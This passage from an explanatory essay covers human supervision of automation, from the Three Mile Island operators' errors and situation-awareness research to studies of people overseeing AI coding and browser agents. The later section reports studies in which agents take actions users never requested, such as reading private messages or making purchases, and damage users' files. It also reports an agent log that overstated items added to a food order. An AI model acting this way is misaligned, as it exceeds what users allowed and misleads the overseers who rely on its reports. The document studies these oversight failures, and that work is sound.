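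Operators had made a similar mistake in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency cooling. The mistake had no serious consequences because the plant was running at only 9 per cent power and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. Since two crews at different plants misread the same pattern in the same way, a gap in what operators knew about the reactor explains the mistake better than the conditions in one control room. The alarms at Three Mile Island may still have contributed, because a crew with fewer of them might have had time to wonder why the pressure was falling.

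The evidence that intervention did harm is much stronger. One bad intervention also led to others. With little water coming in, the reactor water boiled, which pushed the pressurizer level higher. This seemed to confirm that the system was too full, so the operators drained more water. Later, the circulating pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam along with water. The operators turned them off to prevent damage, which stopped the forced flow of water through the core.

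The boiling and draining reinforced each other through the plant's physics and the operators' reading of one gauge. A swarm operator might similarly keep resending a command because the robots haven't settled. This loop didn't depend on trust. The accident also gives little support to Clare's link from intervention to workload, because turning down a pump takes only a moment. The extra work came later, from alarms and shaking pumps as the reactor lost water.

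The record contains no evidence that the operators intervened because they already distrusted the automation, which is how Clare's loop starts. Frederick testified that the emergency cooling was adding too much water. He also left one pump running at a low rate, which makes more sense if he thought the flow was too strong than if he thought the system had no reason to be on. Some retellings suggest otherwise, including a fortieth-anniversary statement by the Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), an anti-nuclear campaign group, which said the operators assumed the cooling had come on by mistake.

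Nobody asked the operators to rate their trust before the accident, so they may have had doubts. But the record clearly shows misplaced trust only in the indicator light.

Other investigations blamed the accident on "operator error". The commission agreed that the operators' actions turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but it didn't accept this as the fundamental cause. It pointed to poor training, confusing procedures, a badly designed control room and the failure to pass on what had happened at Davis-Besse. An NRC official told the commission that his colleagues had thought of the operator as "a force for good", so leaving operators out of a safety analysis seemed cautious. But this meant their analyses ignored the possibility that an operator would turn off a safety system that was working.

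### Does "loss of situation awareness" explain the accident?

The operators didn't know that the valve was open, didn't understand what the pressurizer level meant and didn't foresee that the core would be uncovered. A modern investigator might well call this a loss of situation awareness. That description is accurate, but it may not explain why the operators cut back the cooling.

Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, distinguished between using "situation awareness" to describe what happened and using it as a cause. He valued the description because it draws attention to how people and their surroundings together determine what matters, but he thought that using the term as a cause leads to circular reasoning. If we say the operators cut the cooling because they had lost situation awareness, we have explained the error only if we have evidence of that loss other than the fact that they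 cut the cooling.

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel extended the criticism in *Human factors and folk models* (2004). Their main example was complacency, the idea that people stop checking automation because it usually works, but their criticisms also apply to situation awareness. They argued that such "folk models" replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts. They also argued that nobody can prove the models wrong and that people soon stretch them to situations they were never meant for.

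Three Mile Island shows why the first criticism matters. "Loss of situation awareness" covers the operator who missed a light hidden by a tag, the crew who believed a misleading light and the supervisor who explained away a hot pipe, but the label doesn't help anyone find the remedies. Moving the tag, wiring the light to the valve's actual position and fixing the small leak that kept the pipe hot could have prevented these mistakes.

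Dekker later objected on moral grounds too, because a term that researchers had introduced to help operators had become a way of blaming them. In *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), he called a loss of awareness "merely the difference between what you knew then versus what I know now". After any accident, an investigator can find a fact that somebody didn't know. Dekker cites a count in which 85 per cent of the 1996 reports by Australia's air safety investigators mentioned a loss of situation awareness. He also describes a criminal trial in which prosecutors argued that an operator had lost it and was therefore negligent in causing two deaths.

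Researchers have used the term in much the same way. *Situation Awareness and Team Performance*, a paper on measuring and training awareness, cites a review that found a lack of awareness was the leading cause among more than 200 aviation mishaps. The reviewers must have inferred this from reports of what went wrong, unless someone had measured the pilots' awareness before they crashed. The finding may reflect only that pilots in accidents nearly always didn't know something important.

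### The replies

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens answered Dekker and his co-authors in 2008. They argued that a large body of experiments supports the concepts of situation awareness, workload and trust, and that researchers can measure each one. They also distinguished awareness from attention, memory, workload, decisions and performance. In their view, awareness has a "ground truth" because an experimenter can compare what a person believes with what is happening.

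This answers the charge of circularity well, at least in the laboratory. In the Atlanta study of air traffic controllers, Endsley and Rodgers stopped the replay two minutes before the aircraft came too close and asked the controllers what they knew. Their scores didn't depend on how the replay ended. Controllers could have scored high before an error or low before an uneventful few minutes, so the claim that poor awareness leads to errors could have turned out false.

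A large number of studies is less persuasive on its own, because researchers who assume that awareness is something in the head and design a questionnaire for it will get scores whether or not the idea is sound. The scores need to predict something that simpler measures, such as experience or display quality, don't already predict.

In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley argued that the criticisms of her model rested on misunderstandings. She denied, for example, that the model describes only what happens in the head, and pointed out that it includes a feedback loop through which people gather information and act on their surroundings. In *Situation Awareness* (2015), a commentary on her paper, Wickens agreed with her about the misunderstandings and stressed the difference between awareness and the choices people make.

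That difference matters because, if awareness always rose and fell with results, the critics would be right that it was only another name for results. But the distinction doesn't help with Three Mile Island, where nobody could pause the accident to ask the operators what they believed. Most of what we know about their beliefs comes from testimony they gave afterwards, when they knew what had happened to the core and that people blamed them for it.

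The testimony still explains more than the general label "loss of situation awareness" does, though the label is a reasonable heading for the mistake. If Frederick and his colleagues believed that the system was too full, that belief explains why they cut back the pumps, drained water and didn't look harder for a leak. We can trace the belief to a gauge and a training rule that existed before the accident.

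Investigators in 1979 did not use the term "situation awareness". According to *State-of-Science*, a review of situation awareness in individuals, teams and systems, hardly anyone used it before 1988.

### Awareness as a property of the whole system

Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and colleagues defend the concept in another way. They propose a theory of distributed situation awareness, in which awareness belongs to the whole system of people and equipment, and no single person has to hold all of it. Researchers using this approach map who had which information and how it passed between people, displays and documents, rather than trying to work out what each person was thinking. *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015), a reply to Dekker from this group, accepts that his criticism would be right if the concept treated people as broken components, but argues that systems, rather than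 people, lose awareness.

The approach fits Three Mile Island well, because the information the operators needed existed. The pipe temperature was on record. At 4:11 a.m. an alarm warned of water collecting at the bottom of the reactor building, and soon afterwards someone in another building phoned Frederick to report that the water was more than six feet deep. Instruments showed the pressure and temperature of the reactor water, but no display combined them to show that it was boiling. Some important indicators were on the back of the control panel.

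Some of the missing information was held outside the plant. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior Babcock & Wilcox engineer had urged the company to give operators clear instructions not to turn off the emergency cooling in this situation. The company sent none. The NRC and an engineer at another electricity company had also identified the danger, but nobody passed their warnings on to the plants. A test of Frederick's awareness at 4:05 a.m. would show only that he lacked this information, but a map of how information travelled would include the failures to pass it on.

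Endsley objects that displays and reports aren't aware of anything. She argues that information nobody has taken in is only a possible source of awareness, and that if a theory counts it as awareness, a system might qualify as well informed when no one in it understands what is going on. Three Mile Island would qualify easily by that standard, because the facts were spread over its pipes, panels and filing cabinets. Stanton and colleagues reasonably reply that awareness comes from information moving through the system to where people need it. Much of the information at Three Mile Island didn't get there.

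The disagreement is partly about which question to ask. The wider view is more useful for deciding what to repair, since it leads investigators to the valve light, the alarm system and the unsent instructions. The narrower view is necessary for studying Clare's loop, which concerns how a person's workload changes what that same person understands. Attributing awareness to the system instead of the person doesn't remove the circularity, because an investigator who says that "the system lost awareness", with no evidence except the accident, is still only renaming the accident.

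### Measuring awareness before anything goes wrong

Situation awareness can explain an error only if someone measures it before the outcome is known, using questions chosen in advance. The pipe temperature was one of hundreds of readings at 4:05 a.m., though with hindsight anyone can pick it out as the one that mattered.

A simulator experiment could test how alarms and the valve light affect operators' situation awareness and their decision to cut back cooling in this accident. Researchers would give trained crews the same stuck valve, with either a few alarms or more than a hundred, and with a light that showed either the valve's true position or only the signal sent to it. Before anyone touched the emergency pumps, the researchers would freeze the simulation, as in SAGAT, and ask whether the valve was open, whether the system was gaining or losing water, and whether the core would still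 be covered in ten minutes. They would then restart the simulation and record who cut back the cooling.

If crews with more alarms gave worse answers, and crews with worse answers cut the cooling more often, the experiment would support the overload part of Clare's loop. If the misleading light produced wrong answers even with few alarms, the main problem would be the display. If crews who knew the valve was open cut the cooling just as often as those who didn't, poor awareness of the leak wouldn't be why they cut it, and the researchers should look at the training instead.

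Researchers could also ask the crews, before the simulation began, how much they trusted the emergency cooling. If the less trusting crews then cut the cooling back more often than equally well-informed crews who trusted it, that would be evidence that distrust leads to intervention, which the accident itself can't provide.

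## The opposite failure: trusting too much and intervening too late

Automation sometimes needs a person to step in, and an operator who trusts it too much may do so too late. This is the opposite of what happened at Three Mile Island, where the operators would have saved the core by leaving the emergency cooling alone. In Clare's loop, intervening less lowers workload, which improves awareness. That makes sense for an overloaded operator, but one who has time to spare and does less may also know less about what is going on.

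People who have been overseeing automation are often slower or less accurate when they have to take over than people who were doing the task by hand all along. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, divide it into two parts. The operator has to detect that something has failed and then work out what state the system is in.

### When the expert system failed

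Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the problem in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made decisions in a navigation task, most of them with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend or choose an action. The amount of help varied over five levels:

- The participant decided alone.
- The expert system made a recommendation, and the participant decided.
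- The expert system chose, but acted only if the participant agreed.
- The expert system acted unless the participant vetoed its choice.
- The expert system acted entirely by itself.

The expert system then failed, and everyone had to decide without it. People who had been using full automation took longer to decide and had poorer situation awareness than people who had worked by hand throughout. Those at the intermediate levels of automation, who had kept some control, were less affected.

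The loss was in comprehension, the second of Endsley's three levels. Participants using automation could still report what the display showed, but they understood less of what it meant for their decision. Their workload ratings didn't vary with the level of automation, so overload before the failure probably doesn't explain the loss. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people watched the information without using it to decide anything.

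That explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Someone who has made no decisions all session is also out of practice, and might be slow at first even if she understood the situation perfectly. The delay matters more for a pilot recovering from a stall, who can't spare a few more seconds, than for a driver choosing a route, who usually can.

### Why people lose track of automation

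Poor monitoring is the best-known explanation for late intervention. Checking reliable automation less often is sensible, so an operator is complacent only when they check too little.

Suppose each check takes five seconds, and every minute that a fault goes unnoticed creates a minute of extra work. If the operator checks every *T* minutes and faults occur at random *F* times an hour, a fault goes unnoticed for half of *T* on average, and

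Seconds lost per hour = 300 ÷ *T* + 30 × *F* × *T*

The first term is the time she spends checking and the second is the extra work from faults. With one fault an hour, she loses the least time by checking about every 3 minutes. With one fault every hundred hours, the best interval is about 32 minutes. She loses much less time overall with the more reliable automation, 19 seconds an hour instead of 190. But when a fault occurs, it goes unnoticed for an average of 16 minutes instead of 1.6, even though she is checking as often as she should.

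One way to answer Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint that complacency is only a label is to calculate how often an operator ought to check and compare that with how often she does. If she checks every half-hour and that is the best interval, she isn't complacent, even though she will sometimes discover a fault late. If a fault could kill someone, the calculation should include the possible deaths, and the best interval will be much shorter.

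People may not be able to keep up that shorter interval, though. *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) cites reports from California in which Waymo's test cars went an average of 5,596 miles in 2017 between disengagements, when the automated driving stops and a person takes over. At 30 miles an hour, a driver would have watched the road for more than 180 hours between disengagements. However, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier research on partly automated cars as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on, but others didn't.

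Checking more often wouldn't solve the problem of passive processing. An operator who plans a search herself has to ask which drone is nearest, how much fuel it has and what it will miss by going. If she only watches the scheduler's drones, she may see every turn without asking those questions. When the scheduler stops, she knows where the drones are but not why. The participants in the navigation experiment seem to have been in a similar position.

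Automation can also remove feedback. A pilot flying by hand feels the aircraft start to pull to one side, but an autopilot may quietly correct for the pull until it reaches its limit and switches off. Endsley's slides note that designers remove some feedback intentionally and some by accident. In either case, even a pilot who is watching carefully may have nothing to notice.

Endsley concludes from this that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to have the awareness they need to take over. She calls this the automation conundrum. Better automation therefore fails less often, but each failure can be harder to handle.

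### Eighteen experiments combined

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues looked for this trade-off in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. Automation has a higher degree if it does more of a given job, or if it goes beyond collecting and analysing information to choosing actions and carrying them out.

Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by each outcome, treating two conditions as tied unless they differed significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings match perfectly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and 0 if they are unrelated.

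| Outcome as automation increased | Average tau | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | 16 |
| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 | 12 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |
| Performance by hand after the automation failed | −0.34 | 9 |

With more automation, people did better while it worked but worse once it failed. This pattern is called the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

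The evidence is strongest for the benefits in routine work. The fall in workload wasn't statistically significant, and the fall in awareness only just was. Awareness fell in five experiments, didn't change in four and rose in two. One of the two was *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), in which people also reported a higher workload with more automation. Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect. An experiment gets the same score whether more automation adds one second or one minute to the time someone needs after a failure, as long as the difference is statistically significant.

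Onnasch and colleagues argue that operators become much more vulnerable when automation goes from analysing information to choosing what to do. Six of the experiments covered this shift, with an average tau of −0.90 for performance after a failure. This supports the idea that making decisions keeps people informed. But only two of the six appear to have measured performance after a failure, and members of the same team ran both. The researchers also looked for this pattern after seeing the data, so the idea is promising but still needs a proper test.

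### Do professionals show the same effect?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, doubt that it applies there. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students. Three of those four measured awareness and found no effect. Only one, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a failure, and it found no effect either. They also argue that real plants combine so many automatic controllers, protections and programs that ranking them on a single scale is guesswork.

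Three null results are weak evidence of no effect, especially when one of the experiments had only six participants. But they mean the meta-analysis provides little direct support for the trade-off among professionals.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then reported their own experiment. Licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a simulator of a complete nuclear plant. A computer system helped them test the plant's pressure relief system, with one manual condition and three degrees of automation. Awareness rose as automation increased, the opposite of the lumberjack effect. The expected changes in workload and in performance after a failure didn't appear.

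Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who conducted the meta-analysis, objected in their reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, that the aid never failed. A valve in the plant failed to close, and a working aid might well help a crew deal with that. They also objected to the measure of awareness, which asked crews how important various readings were. A crew can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.

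The accident at Three Mile Island supports the objection about awareness. The operators knew that the relief valve's position was important, but they thought the valve was shut. They might have scored high on a questionnaire about what was important while the reactor was losing its water.

The objection about the valve is less decisive. Nuclear operators do have to handle stuck relief valves, so it is useful to know that more automation didn't make the crews worse at it. But this result doesn't show what happens when people trust an aid that is itself wrong, which is the case that matters for overtrust.

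Wickens and colleagues add that the study had only eight crews and no measure of routine performance, and that the crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning had given these reports little weight because performance hadn't changed. Crews can misjudge their own performance, but eight crews might also be too few to show a real change in it. Each crew also worked under every condition, so crews may have been expecting something to break in the later ones.

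The nuclear experiment therefore doesn't refute the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues accept that its relevance to real workplaces is still an open question. Jamieson and Skraaning are right that designers shouldn't assume results from students with a few hours' training apply to a licensed crew.

### Taking over in simulated airspace

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), a more recent experiment, compared two degrees of automation when the aid failed. In it, 204 students acted as air traffic controllers for three half-hour sessions, accepting aircraft into a sector, handing them off as they left and preventing conflicts, in which two aircraft would come too close.

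Half the students had automation that resolved conflicts by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. The other half had an aid that only highlighted pairs of aircraft flying towards the same point at the same height. Some of these pairs would miss each other, so the students had to judge which ones needed action. Both handled 24 of the 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six, which the students had to find and resolve themselves.

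Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, but they resolved about as many, with no significant difference. Part of the delay may reflect caution or lack of practice. Students with the highlighting aid had been resolving conflicts all session and raised more false alarms, so they may have been more willing to act.

Griffiths and colleagues paused the task every three minutes and asked students to rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. They then compared each student's ratings before a failure with that student's average. When students rated their workload one point above their average, their odds of resolving the missed conflict were 1.75 times lower. A student who normally resolves 80 per cent of missed conflicts would then resolve about 70 per cent. When students rated their fatigue one point above their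 average, the odds were 1.4 times lower.

When students trusted the automation one point more than usual, their odds of catching its mistake were 1.36 times higher, the opposite of what one would expect from overtrust. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that trust may have risen because students had learned to predict the automation better, including when it would fail. Alternatively, students may have trusted it more when they were less busy or less tired. The researchers can't rule this out because they analysed each rating separately.

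In an earlier experiment by the same group, students whose trust rose took longer to intervene, which is much closer to the usual account of overtrust. The group didn't replicate this result in 2025, although it used the same automation and the same number of students. So higher trust doesn't reliably predict late intervention, at least among students who have watched the automation fail several times in an afternoon.

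The study didn't measure situation awareness, so it can't show whether poorer awareness caused the 12-second delay. It also measured the students' workload before the failures, not during them. The results do suggest that someone who is already busy or tired when automation fails is more likely to miss the failure. The researchers hope that software could eventually use such ratings to determine when to take on more work or hand some back.

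### How overtrust becomes overload

Overtrust can keep an operator's workload low for a long time and then raise it quickly. Suppose software directs four drones, and the operator has to take over if it fails. After the failure, one drone runs out of instructions each minute, and each takes her 30 seconds to redirect. If she notices after one minute, she has one drone to redirect and 30 seconds to spare before the next. If she notices after four minutes, all four are waiting and she has two minutes of work to catch up on.

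Besides redirecting the drones, she has to find out where each one has been and what it was supposed to do next, which an operator who had been following the mission would already know. She is therefore least aware of the situation when the demand on her is highest, and catching up takes some of the time she needs to redirect the drones.

Average workload would hide this. If she is busy for 20 per cent of the first 17 minutes of a mission and all of the last three, her utilisation for the whole mission is 32 per cent. A designer who saw only that figure might conclude that she had too little to do and give her another drone.

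Overtrust can also reinforce itself. An operator who trusts the software more checks it less, notices fewer of its small mistakes, and so trusts it even more. Unlike Clare's loop, this one doesn't depend on the operator being overloaded, and she may feel that everything is going well. The loop usually ends when the software makes an obvious mistake.

Her trust may then fall too far. If she has just spent three frantic minutes rescuing four drones, she may start correcting software that is still right most of the time, which is where Clare's loop begins. Someone who started observing her then would see an overloaded, distrustful operator who intervenes too much, and might mistakenly advise her to trust the software more, even though she got into trouble by trusting it too much.

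### Telling the two paths apart

Both paths can end with high workload, poor awareness and bad results, so researchers have to look at what happened earlier.

| What to record | Starting from undertrust | Starting from overtrust |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before the trouble | Lower than the automation deserves | Higher than it deserves |
| Interventions before the trouble | Frequent, many of them unhelpful | Few, including when small faults needed one |
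| Checks on the automation | Often more than it needs | Fewer than the risk justifies |
| Workload | Climbs with the interventions | Stays low, then jumps when the operator takes over |
| Awareness | Falls as workload climbs | Falls while workload is still low |
| Rerun without the interventions | Better result | Worse result |
| Rerun with an earlier takeover | No better, or worse | Better result |

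The reruns are the most informative part of the record because they show whether the interventions came too early or too late. The rest of the record is needed to explain why. An operator may step in late because she trusted the software too much, but she may also have been busy with something else, or the display may have given no sign of the fault. Overtrust is a less likely explanation if her workload was already high before the failure, or if she was checking as often as she should have been.

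Freezing the simulation before the fault and questioning the operator would also help distinguish passive processing from overload. If she has little to do and can say where the drones are but not what they are doing, the problem is more likely to be passive processing. If she is busy and doesn't know where half of them are, it is more likely to be overload.

An operator can also trust one function of a system too little and another too much. Suppose she distrusts the way the scheduler chooses search areas but trusts it completely to send drones home for fuel. She spends the mission correcting the search, which takes up the attention she needs to monitor fuel. She never looks at the fuel gauges, so she doesn't notice when the scheduler fails to recall a drone.

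## Supervising AI agents

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that can take actions as well as write answers. Given a goal, it may search files, edit code, run commands or click through websites, often for many steps before it stops. The person who sets the goal becomes a supervisor, much like Clare's operator. Most of the evidence on supervising agents comes from programming, where people adopted agents early and can test the agents' work.

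### Approving actions or watching for trouble

In one common arrangement, the agent pauses before an action, shows the user what it is about to do and waits for permission. This was the default in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, until August 2026, when the company began replacing it on several plans with automated checks. The user knows from the prompt when to look, but she has to work out what a single command will do, often without having followed the steps that led to it. Each prompt also interrupts whatever else she is doing.

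When an agent runs freely and the user can stop it at any time, she has time for other work. But she has to notice problems herself, so complacency becomes a risk. She also needs to know the task well enough to tell an unusual but correct step from a mistake.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers set limits on agents in advance, planned the work with them and reviewed it afterwards. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Long unsupervised runs may be less common than the publicity suggests. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and others of 86 deployed systems, in which 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

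### Approval fatigue

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove that users click without reading, though people often take such figures that way. If one command in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99 per cent of commands. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the agent's proposed plans, so they evidently read some of what it shows them, although a plan is also more likely than a routine command to need changing.

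A better test is to show people a command they ought to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command appeared early in the session, compared with about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

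Approval fatigue could explain that decline, but testers who click quickly also get through more prompts, so those who had already seen 50 may have been careless from the start. The testers also weren't working on their own code and had little to lose. These are the company's own figures, and it published them to explain why it was replacing the prompts. Still, 17 per cent is a very poor result even for people who had seen few prompts, so fatigue can't be the whole problem.

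Approval may fail partly because the prompts are hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports in which agents damaged people's files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, which the study attributes to the hundreds of prompts a session that users would otherwise have to answer. In 31, the prompt lacked information the user needed. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever is inside the file. A rested user with plenty of time would have the same difficulty. Since the study covers only cases that ended in damage, it can't show how often approval fails.

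An independent experiment gives mixed evidence on whether fewer prompts would help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had 113 people with no software background supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading her private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and prompted participants about the rest. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

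| | Approve everything | Model decides what to ask | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions approved, when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who approved everything spent about eight seconds on each prompt. At that rate, 200 prompts would take more than 26 minutes, so it's easy to see why users switch them off. But the groups with fewer prompts didn't make better decisions about the ones they saw. The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which put most decisions off until later. Its members then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, and felt as much in control as everyone else.

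The sessions lasted only about eleven minutes, so participants had little chance to get tired. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out approval fatigue, but it shows that people approve actions they didn't request long before fatigue sets in. Not every approval was a mistake. Most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Yan also added people to the third group after random assignment had ended.

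### Do experienced users interrupt instead?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) supports the view that people who stop approving each action are supervising in another way rather than no longer supervising. People with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it act without any approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent among people with around 750. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the work between a user message and the agent's next stop), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

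Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions among experienced users as a change of strategy, from checking every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, and it's a good reason not to measure oversight by the number of approvals. But the rise doesn't show that these users watch closely.

Interruptions are counted per turn rather than per minute. An agent that doesn't have to wait for permission can do more in a turn, which gives the user more time to interrupt. If the chance of an interruption in any minute stayed the same and turns became twice as long, the rate would rise from 5 per cent to nearly 10 per cent even if users were no more vigilant.

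The experienced users may also differ from other users and may have interrupted a lot from the beginning. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging at least five a day. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, about 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7 per cent, the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic used its own model to classify the interruptions and doesn't break the reasons down by users' level of experience.

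Whether oversight improves as users gain experience depends on the share of the agent's mistakes they catch. If new users catch 20 per cent of mistakes by approving each step, oversight has improved if experienced users catch 30 per cent by interrupting, but has got worse if they catch 10 per cent. The published rates are consistent with either outcome.

### Checking without finding the fault

Small experiments show that people can spend time on an agent's work and still miss its faults. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people do Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a fault that made the checks fail, and sometimes had a fault that the checks missed. The researchers recorded participants' clicks and gaze and asked how confident they were.

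People readily noticed the faults that made the checks fail, but they often missed the ones that didn't, while feeling highly confident. Many of those who missed a fault had run general checks that couldn't have exposed it, and some had found evidence of it but misread it. A log of their activity would have looked like effective supervision, even though they had missed the fault.

In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, Dissanayake and colleagues heard that repeated success made people check less, and that an obvious failure brought their attention back. One person said that finding a made-up citation "snapped me out of it". Nobody knows how long the renewed attention lasts. The account fits the loop of growing overtrust better than Clare's loop, since these users checked less because things were going well.

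*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports similar lapses with an agent that uses a web browser. Twelve employees of a technology company ran three tasks at once. In the hardest task, calculating how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of the twelve completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In another task, one participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to a food order when the basket had gained only two.

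The agent's record of its own steps was too long for people to check comfortably. Summaries were quicker to read but could hide the step that had gone wrong. In a follow-up study, people who accepted a wrong answer often did so because the process seemed reasonable. Using a new display the researchers built, another twelve people found errors faster but not significantly more accurately, and were more confident in the agent when they missed one.

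### Why AI is harder to keep track of

*A Situation Awareness Perspective on Human-AI Interaction* (2022) notes that Endsley's original theory hardly covered intelligent agents. Endsley took up the subject in *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), arguing that AI keeps the old problems of automation and adds new ones, because it takes over the thinking part of a job and its workings are hard to see.

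Endsley's account fits her three levels of situation awareness well. The more a system adapts, the harder it is to keep an accurate mental model of it. An operator can learn once that drones fly home to refuel, but a programmer who has learned how an agent handles database changes may find that it handles the next one differently. The programmer also can't easily see the limits of what the AI knows, so she doesn't know where to look for mistakes, and its biases can affect her own judgement. It is also harder to judge how far to trust an AI that communicates naturally, because a wrong answer can sound as fluent as a right one.

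This argument comes from earlier research on automation, and Endsley didn't test it on people supervising agents. The browser study supports the point about plausible explanations. There is also some evidence that lack of context makes the problem worse. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023), people used a computer's advice to decide whether to land a probe on Mars. Those who first saw the weather, satellite positions and entry angle made better judgements about the landing and were better at recognising when the advice was wrong. But the computer only gave advice, and its answers were fixed beforehand. With an agent, the user may have to reconstruct the context of an hour's work.

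### When agents write code faster than people can read it

In a software company, the person who has to check an agent's work often isn't the one who asked for it. Programmers submit each change as a pull request, a proposal that a colleague can read before it becomes part of the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one medium-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double output per engineer within a year.

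By the end, pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their level in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90 per cent of them to AI. The number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
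| Reviewed by software | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the change, because the total was growing. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterwards, and the number with no human reviewer rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. Reviews with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, nearly in proportion to the number of reviewers. It looks as though each person had time for a roughly fixed number of careful reviews and approved the rest without comment. He et al. found the same pattern in the typical reviewer, who kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while silent approvals doubled.

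The study's strongest evidence of cause and effect concerns output. It compared each developer before and after starting to use AI with colleagues whose use hadn't changed. The figures on reviewing are only trends at one company, which began letting software approve some changes by itself late in the study. Some of the fall in human review therefore came from a management decision rather than tired reviewers. Reviewers may also have read a change carefully and approved it without comment.

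Reviewers didn't seem to scrutinise AI code less. Compared with other changes by the same author in the same month, changes labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review. They drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to merge after the first comment. The review load rose for all code, AI-written or not.

Other studies suggest that the extra load is common, though review has changed in different ways. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8 per cent of 239 survey respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that rising volume pushes teams towards using AI for review as well. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-written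 changes less often in public code from AI developers, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very productive accounts may explain it.

The company's results don't show that lighter review did harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which rules out a sudden collapse in quality. But this measure would miss security holes that nobody has found yet and code that nobody understands well enough to repair.

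### Does interrupting an agent make its work worse?

Intervening too early could plausibly disrupt an AI agent's work. Suppose an agent is renaming a function that appears in ten files and has finished four. The program won't run at that moment, just as a swarm looks disorderly before it settles. A user who sees the errors and tells the agent to fix them may divert it to a problem that would have disappeared in another minute.

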